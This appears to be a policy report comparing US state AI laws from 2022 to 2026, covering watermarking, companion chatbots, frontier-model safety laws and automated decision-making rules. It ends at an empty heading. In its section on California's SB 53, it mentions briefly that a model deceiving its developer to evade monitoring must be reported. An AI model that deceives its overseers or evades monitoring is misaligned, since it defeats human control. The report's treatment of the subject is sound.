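Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, collected 43 bills and laws on identifying AI-generated content, dating from January 2022 to January 2025. Seven, or 16 percent, had become law. These were the European Union's AI Act and six of the 32 state measures, two from California and one each from Colorado, Florida, Utah and Wisconsin. None of the ten federal bills passed. The state rate of about 19 percent was somewhat higher than MultiState's rates for AI bills generally, but the researchers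 found the measures by searching three trackers and official European records for keywords, so they may have missed some.

Fábrega and colleagues call the other 36 measures rejected, but most lapsed when their legislative sessions ended. Louisiana's governor vetoed one, citing free speech and the need for more study. Lapsed proposals can return. In 2026, Washington, Arizona, California, Illinois and New York all advanced bills requiring companies to attach metadata about a file's origin, according to Engine.

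Even if a watermarking rule becomes law, the public may have little way to check compliance, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has invisibly watermarked its output without a detector. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. Only Amazon offered the public a tool to detect them.

### Companion chatbots

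Companion chatbots became the most active subject of state AI legislation in 2026. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and by November its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) covered nearly 126 bills in 37 states. In the tracker's August edition, Gluck and Fryc (2026) listed 16 enacted laws, five of them from 2025. California and New York each enacted another that autumn, bringing the 2026 total to at least 13. Roughly one bill in ten became law, so the intense interest in chatbots did not make each bill unusually likely to pass. Brennen counts 14 laws by July 1 because he includes similar measures that the tracker leaves out.

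Most of these laws follow the ones that California and New York enacted in 2025. Chatbot operators must tell users that they are talking to software, and must have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. Many operators must also repeat the disclosure every three hours, or every hour for children in some states, and keep sexual content away from minors. Washington also requires operators to report publicly on safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found that the safeguards proposed by March were mostly reactive. Many bills required a chatbot to offer crisis resources after a user expressed distress, but none required it to end a risky conversation automatically.

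Chatbot bills differ more in how they are enforced. Most rely on the state attorney general, while Oregon's law also lets individuals sue. Engine calls it the first chatbot law to do so, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's 2025 law already allowed private lawsuits. Engine also reports that Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. That claim needs checking against the statute, since Gluck and Fryc's August list of enacted laws omits the Tennessee measure.

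The parties disagree most over how to deal with children's access. Bills with Republican support are more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight, according to Brennen. Georgia's SB 540, sponsored by a Republican, requires age verification, and a Republican bill in Arizona, which the governor vetoed, called for parental consent or monitoring tools. But a Democratic senator sponsored Michigan's SB 760, which would also make companies verify users' ages. None of the five chatbot laws from 2025 set up a robust age-verification system.

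California's dispute over children and chatbots began with AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior. That is a demanding test because a chatbot's replies are hard to predict. Supporters responded with a ballot initiative, the Kids AI Safety Act. In mid-2026, Engine expected it to qualify for the November ballot.

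Legislators took a different approach in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It requires chatbot companies to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The law is less restrictive than AB 1064 because it lets companies offer the product, but the audit makes its oversight duty stronger than that of most chatbot laws.

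Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that New York Governor Hochul signed a law in late October that bans companion chatbots from a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behavior with children, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general can sue violators, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law harder to enforce.

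### Party sponsorship and control

Brennen found that the share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32 percent in 2025 to 31 percent in the first half of 2026. The share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11 to 7 percent. He argues that the parties are nonetheless choosing more similar subjects, including mental health, professional licensing and sexual images made without consent.

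Chatbots are his main example. By his count, only California and New York, both controlled by Democrats, enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2025. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic and eight Republican states enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws. The change looks smaller on the Future of Privacy Forum's broader list, because Republicans were the lead sponsors of two of its five chatbot laws from 2025, in Utah and New Hampshire.

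Sponsorship is also an incomplete measure of party support. Gluck and Fryc list committees as the sponsors of the 2026 chatbot laws in Idaho, Iowa and Oregon. New York passed one of its chatbot laws as part of the state budget. A count of individual sponsors would not show which party proposed these laws.

Party control had little visible effect on whether a state passed any AI law. By July 1, 2026, 69 percent of states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers had enacted one, compared with 61 percent of states where Republicans held all three. Three of the Republican-controlled states, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, had no regular session that year, and leaving them out would roughly close the gap.

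Democrats will have full control of six more states in 2027 after the November 2026 elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the parties keep their current preferences, the change is more likely to affect provisions such as age verification than the number of states that legislate on AI.

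## Were laws on the most capable AI models weakened before they passed?

California and New York weakened their laws on frontier models before any company had to obey them. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. New York's governor signed a bill in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to replace the text. Illinois took a stricter approach in 2026 and required yearly outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had once proposed.

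A law counts as weakened here if it requires less of companies than the bill it came from. Even the mildest of these laws added new legal duties, because California's was the first state law of its kind.

### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The final text of the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, developers would have needed to be able to promptly shut down the model and all copies they controlled. They would also have needed a written safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it.

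Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

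SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor examine their compliance every year from 2026, with access to unredacted documents, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The attorney general could have requested the full version. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

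California legislators rewrote SB 1047 several times before it reached Governor Newsom, loosening some provisions and tightening others. An earlier version would have expanded the crime of perjury and created a Frontier Model Division to receive incident reports, but the final bill did neither. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed adding outside audits starting in 2028, and the final bill changed the start date to 2026.

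Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and signed Wiener's second bill exactly one year later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires developers to publish information, and has no shutdown duty, bar on release or audit. Large frontier developers, which train models above the same 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses.

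The developer must comply with its framework, so it breaks the law if it promises to hold back a dangerous model and then releases it anyway. But the developer sets its own thresholds for danger, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 1047 would have set the limit on release in the statute, which developers could not change.

Incident reporting requirements became slower and narrower. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrower definition of an incident may matter more. SB 1047 covered the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.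 If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights, SB 1047 would have required the company to tell the attorney general within three days, while SB 53 might not require a report until someone was hurt. SB 53 does require a report without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

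Whistleblower protection survived better than any other part of SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for reports, monthly updates to the person who made the report, and quarterly briefings for officers and directors. SB 53 protects a smaller group, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, although other staff keep their ordinary rights under state labor law. SB 1047 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. SB 53 is fairly generous to employees in court, because once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

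The penalties fell sharply from SB 1047 to SB 53. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, that comes to about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class.

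SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way that the headline figures don't show. SB 1047's large fines applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a document or report an incident even if no harm results. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, before or without any public release. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot see them.

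### New York's two versions

New York made similar changes within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. That version barred these developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the bill also covered some smaller models, if a developer had trained them on a frontier model's output at a computing cost above $5 million.

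The chapter amendment of March 2026 repealed and replaced the whole article that the June bill had created, including the ban on unsafe releases, as the amending text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. For the stricter class of duties, legislators replaced the test based on computing power with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The June text would have fully covered a well-funded startup that spends heavily on training but sells little, while the amended act leaves it outside the stricter class.

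The June text set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut both by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster). The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Governor Hochul had pressed for much lower penalties, and called the resulting stakes modest. Davis Wright Tremaine noted reports that she had wanted a flat $1 million, so the higher penalty for repeat violations was probably a concession to the sponsors.

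Other parts of the June bill survived, including the 72-hour reporting deadline, and Morrison Foerster found the core transparency requirements largely intact. The amended act also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no close equivalent, since SB 53 lets its Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only to recognize federal reporting standards as sufficient. New York's office could make the act's duties stricter without a new statute, or could interpret them leniently.

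The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no explicit limit of this kind. The difference is unlikely to matter for a chatbot sold nationwide.

### Illinois requires audits and California makes them optional

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes a description of the state as a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". Most of the act follows California's and New York's laws, but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent outsider, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,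 2026) describes as a significant step beyond those laws.

Large frontier developers must undergo the audit starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors need proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and must have no financial conflicts. They assess whether the company has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

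SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a developer took reasonable care to prevent critical harm and whether it obeyed the bar on release. The law firms' summaries of SB 315 mention no such bar. *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, describes the audits as checking whether developers meet their own safety commitments. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a precise framework, though publishing the framework would at least expose its vagueness.

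Illinois matches California on four whistleblower protections: an anonymous internal process, monthly updates, quarterly summaries for directors and access to a state hotline. Davis Wright Tremaine also cites these as evidence that Illinois's protection is stronger, but the text of California's SB 53 already provides all four. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

Illinois legislators also softened their bill. Amendments moved a start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue, according to radio station Rewind 93.5's report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The delay must mainly concern the audits, because Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the act's effective date. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation.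 Other amendments added obligations for large developers, which must file disclosure statements with the state and pay fees to cover the cost of running the law.

California returned to the subject of audits two months later, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit, although some coverage, including Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, gave the impression that both do.

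SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), AI developers and deployers do not have to hire such an organization or be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

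AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first join a public registry. Registered auditors must stay independent of the company, tell it what they could not examine, and keep their records for ten years. They may not evaluate their own work. The agency can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text and earlier versions.

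Legislators weakened AB 1405 before it passed. Earlier versions would have opened enrollment in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act starts in 2029 and only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The longer ban would have reduced auditors' incentive to be lenient with companies they hope to work for.

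The table compares the seven texts along the lines of the five-question sheet.

| Text | Who is bound | Power to stop a model | Outside audit | Incident reports | Main penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Shutdown capability and bar on unsafe release | Mandatory, yearly from 2026 | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
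| SB 53, California | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million revenue | None | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million | In force from January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Developers with over $100 million in compute spending | Bar on unsafe release | None | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, amended | Frontier developers; stricter duties above $500 million revenue | None | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
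| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers; audits for large ones | None in the law firms' summaries | Mandatory, yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | Up to $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 813, California | State agency and the verifiers it designates | None | Voluntary | None | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405, California | AI auditors | None | Regulates auditors, orders no audit | None | Removal from registry | Registration required from January 2029 |

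### Why clauses disappear

Three common explanations for a missing clause are that companies lobbied successfully against it, that it would not have worked, or that the bill could not have become law with it.

Companies lobbied against the bills. Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) describes an intense campaign by the technology industry against SB 1047, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also describes this opposition. Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the bills that the industry targeted in 2025. The dropped clauses were also the ones that could have cost companies most, such as those that could delay a release or tie a fine to the cost of training. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already made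 safety frameworks an industry practice, so its main duty required little that those companies did not already do.

When a bill is weakened after lobbying, the lobbying may not be the cause. SB 1047 passed both chambers despite the campaign against it, with an audit clause that committee members had asked for. By 2026, the industry was also divided. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic both publicly supported Illinois's bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups objected to how it treated liability, standards and open-source work. Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, an organization called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments kept the audit and clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets.

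OpenAI may have changed its position because it had come to accept outside checks, or because SB 315 asked for much less than SB 1047 had. Large developers may also prefer rules that are expensive for their smaller competitors, but that explanation is weaker here because SB 315's audit applies only to large companies.

The case for repairing the bill starts with *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), in which Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He still agreed that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

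SB 53 keeps the fault that Newsom described in SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue test that limits its main duties to fewer developers, and takes no account of where a model is used. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. A defender of the veto could reply that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, and it draws on a state working group's report that did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His demand for rules based on evidence therefore had some effect, but he signed a bill that did not resolve his objection to the threshold.

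The changes to audit requirements are better explained as repair than as weakening. SB 1047 would have required the first audits in 2026, but it gave the state agency until January 2027 to issue the regulations auditors had to follow. A California Chamber of Commerce representative raised a similar problem when she opposed AB 1405 at a hearing reported by Citizen Portal. She called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without them would breed distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill at the same hearing, comparing AI audits with the audited financial statements businesses rely on. The final act partly addresses the Chamber's objection by requiring auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist.

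A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence might prove useless, but waiting for better evidence might leave no time to prevent the harm. That warning supports building up the auditing profession before relying on it, but doesn't justify leaving audits optional indefinitely.

The evidence that legislators gave up clauses to get a bill signed is strongest in California, where one senator sent Governor Newsom two bills on the same subject. Newsom vetoed the first, which included a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing unsafe models, and audits. He signed the second, SB 53, which left these out. In New York, Governor Hochul first proposed nearly copying SB 53. The sponsors accepted her main cuts but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and higher fines for repeat violations.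 Refusing risked a veto, and a signed law gave them something to build on.

SB 813 had a similar history. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Two of the seven members who voted on that version in the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed it. The final version had no commission and won its last Senate vote 37 to 0. The comparison is only suggestive, because the committee and the full Senate are different groups of voters.

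Legislators also cut a clause from SB 813 that would have helped developers. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* explains that an early version let private organizations certify AI systems and created a legal presumption that could protect developers from liability if a certified model caused harm. Under the final act, a court may consider an audit but need not defer to it. Removing the presumption made the law less attractive to companies and strengthened injured people's position, although a count of deleted clauses would have recorded the change as weakening the law.

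The three explanations overlap, so it is difficult to assign a single cause to any deletion. A governor may demand a change because companies persuaded her, and they may have persuaded her by pointing to a real defect. Hochul's insistence on lower fines fits bargaining and industry influence equally well, but it is hard to explain as a repair, since a $10 million maximum is no harder to administer than a $1 million one.

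### The duties that returned

Lobbying was probably not the only influence on these laws, since audits, an expensive duty that companies had defeated, later became law. An audit requirement failed with California's SB 1047 in 2024, and legislators cut one from New York's bill in 2025, but Illinois enacted one in 2026 with the support of two of the largest developers. The 72-hour deadline also failed with SB 1047, but New York kept it and Illinois adopted it. Each state seems to have used the earlier laws as a base and argued mainly about what to add, so a duty dropped in one state could be enacted in another.

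Neither the shutdown requirement nor the ban on unsafe releases has returned in any of the three states, judging by two of the statutes and law firms' accounts of the third. Those duties could have blocked a model's release or shut it down. The duties that survived or came back let outsiders see and check what a developer does. If an audit shows that a model is dangerous, the state can publicize the finding and perhaps fine the company for breaking its own framework, but these laws do not themselves forbid the release.

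Because of the timetable, the first audits will test only Illinois's law. Illinois requires large developers to start hiring auditors in January 2028. California's criteria for expert verifiers are due that same month, and its registration rule begins a year later.

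## What became of state laws on automated decisions about people?

Unlike frontier-model laws, which bind a handful of developers, automated-decision laws apply to any employer, lender, landlord or hospital that uses AI to help make decisions about individuals. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to require such companies to guard against discrimination by AI. In May 2026, before the state had enforced that duty, legislators replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to inform people about automated decisions and offer them a human review. Texas and Connecticut considered broad bills but enacted narrower laws, and Virginia's governor vetoed a broad bill.

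### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the Colorado AI Act, covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as age, race or disability. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a hiring tool that rejected older applicants more often without anyone intending it.

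The act also required specific steps, and a company that took them was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption. Each deployer had to have a risk management program and complete an impact assessment of each system at least once a year and within 90 days of a major change. The assessment had to analyze whether the system risked discrimination and what the deployer had done about it. Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for bias. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the companies using it. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists a similar reporting duty for deployers.

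A deployer had to notify people before a decision was made about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) describes a letter in which he objected to a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules, and asked legislators to refine the act before it was due to take effect in February 2026. His administration had urged the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, to set up a task force instead. The attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill contained too few guardrails.

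Rodriguez and a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, had written identical bills as a model for other states. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's bill. Rodriguez went ahead with his, which left Colorado companies with duties that their competitors elsewhere did not have. Polis wrote in his letter, quoted by Reason Foundation, that protecting consumers from discrimination by AI "is better considered and applied by the federal government".

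### Two years of attempts to change it

Legislators failed to amend the act in their regular 2025 session. Some were already prepared to eliminate the duty of reasonable care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of one unsuccessful bill. Polis then put the act on the agenda of the August special session, which he had called mainly to close a budget gap. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that there were four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. One bill would have repealed the act, while Rodriguez's SB 25B-004 would have rewritten it around disclosure.

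Rodriguez's rewrite failed over liability. According to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, he introduced an amendment late on a Sunday that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which usually means an injured person can recover the full damages from either company. Technology firms objected that no other state had such a rule for AI and that developers would leave Colorado. On Monday, facing defeat, Rodriguez reduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) to a delay of the law until June 30, 2026.

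The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the House passed the delay 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act with Rodriguez, took her name off the bill and said of the technology companies, "They don't want to be responsible." Along with large companies, school boards and school executives asked for more time, saying they could not afford to comply by February.

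In October 2025 Polis convened a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. Its members unanimously supported a draft published on March 17, 2026, according to the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data. President Trump had already criticized the 2024 act in his December 2025 executive order, and in April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, with support from the Justice Department.

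Legislators adopted the draft "nearly verbatim" (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026), but cut the time a company has to correct a violation from 90 days to 60. Rodriguez introduced the bill, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The 2024 bill had passed the House by only 41 to 22.

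### The two texts side by side

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None in the act; other anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management program | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly, and after major changes | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
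| Developer's documentation | Uses, limits, training data and bias testing | Uses, limits and training data |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required; a prominent posting or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the system and data on request |
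| Correction of personal data | Required | Required, but not for scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |
| Start date | February 1, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The new act reaches fewer decisions. Under the 2024 act, an AI output counted if it assisted a decision and could change the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires that the output actually affect the outcome, which will be harder to show. Legislators also dropped legal services from the list of subjects and exempted most decisions by health-care organizations, but not their decisions about employees. The act is broader in the technology it covers, which includes any that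 processes personal data and uses computation to guide a decision. Even a simple scoring formula that isn't usually considered AI could qualify.

Colorado's new act weakened the explanations owed to rejected applicants. The 2024 law would have entitled them to the principal reasons for the decision. The new act requires a plain description of the decision and of the part the technology played, so an applicant could learn that software ranked her low but not why. That falls short of what the sponsors promised. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) argues that people "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The attorney general must adopt rules on these explanations by January 1, 2027, and could use them to narrow the gap. The National Law Review reported in September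 that the rules were still in draft.

The new law improved the definition of human review but widened the exception. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. The 2024 act's official summary mentions no such standard. That act required human review where "technically feasible", which would have excused few companies because a person can nearly always reread a job application. The new law's phrase, "commercially reasonable", may excuse many more, because an employer that uses software to sort thousands of applications can say that reviewing each rejection would cost too much.

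One part of the new act could strengthen victims' position in court. It confirms that they can sue both developers and deployers under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and that using an automated system is no defense. Courts must decide each company's share of the fault. The act also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a developer that sells hiring software can't use its sales contract to pass all the risk to employers. But the developer isn't liable if an employer uses the software in a way the developer never intended or marketed.

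The repeal of the old text takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so read literally, the 2024 duties applied from June 30 until then. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) instead treats the new act as a further delay. A federal magistrate judge had already approved a temporary stay of enforcement in xAI's case.

### For and against the replacement

Supporters of SB 26-189 said it was workable and people on every side had agreed to it. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition stood beside technology firms at the signing, as The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) reported. Rodriguez called it a bill that "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with". Compliance costs were also an argument for changing the law. Reason Foundation cites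 Will Reinhart's estimate that a similar California rule, which applies to larger businesses, would cost each company about $20,000 in its first year. That would be a minor expense for a bank but a significant one for a small landlord or a school district.

EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, objected that legislators had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It listed the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC also criticized the wide exemptions and the lack of a right for individuals to sue. Only some of these complaints are about protections that were lost, since the 2024 act also gave individuals no right to sue and had exemptions for insurers and banks. The new act keeps the exemption for insurers but has no general exemption for banks. Lenders can, however, meet its notice rules with notices they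 already send under federal law if those contain the same information.

Michelle Daily, an attorney and veterinarian, applied for scientific writing jobs at the age of 60 and got no interviews. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience and an unusual range of degrees. She told a Senate committee that the bill was "not ideal", but that its right to human review would have made a difference in her case. It might have, if the employer could not refuse the review because of its cost. But reviewing Daily's application would leave the same filter in place for other older applicants, who could not tell from a single rejection whether the software was screening out people their age. The 2024 act's impact assessments and yearly reviews would have required the employer to look for that pattern.

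Defenders of the rewrite can argue that companies would have written those assessments about themselves and gained a legal presumption in their favor by completing the required steps. Some companies would probably have treated the assessments as a formality, but nobody can say how many because Colorado never tried the system.

The new rights will also depend on a small enforcement staff. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department will rely more on complaints and its own investigations to find discrimination than it would have under the 2024 act, which would have required companies to report any they discovered.

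### Narrower laws in other states

Governor Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, HB 2094, in March 2025. Texas enacted its bill, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), after changing its contents. The first draft, introduced in December 2024, resembled the Colorado act, according to The National Law Review. The version in force since January 1, 2026, instead prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or producing child sexual abuse material.

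TRAIGA still prohibits discrimination by private companies, but only when they develop or deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An employer whose software rejected most applicants over 50 would not violate this rule unless someone had meant the software to do so, although other discrimination laws might apply. The most common worry about such software is that it learns discriminatory patterns from past data, and intent is hard to prove in those cases. Requiring intent therefore removed most of what the first draft would have done about bias.

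Two years after his veto threat, Connecticut Governor Lamont signed an act on May 27, 2026, that includes eight sections on automated employment decisions. The act also covers companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The employment sections took effect on October 1. Unlike Colorado's law, they do not protect applicants for loans or housing.

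California focused on dismissal and discipline. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025 but signed a different version, SB 947, in September 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and that no other state has this ban. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, then tell the worker that the system was used and, on request, describe the data. Employers also may not use a system to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers.

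California's rule is stronger than Colorado's in that it requires a human check before the worker loses the job, and the worker does not have to ask for it. But California's rule covers far fewer decisions, and its value depends on how thoroughly the person doing the check has to investigate.

### Less oversight, or a different kind?

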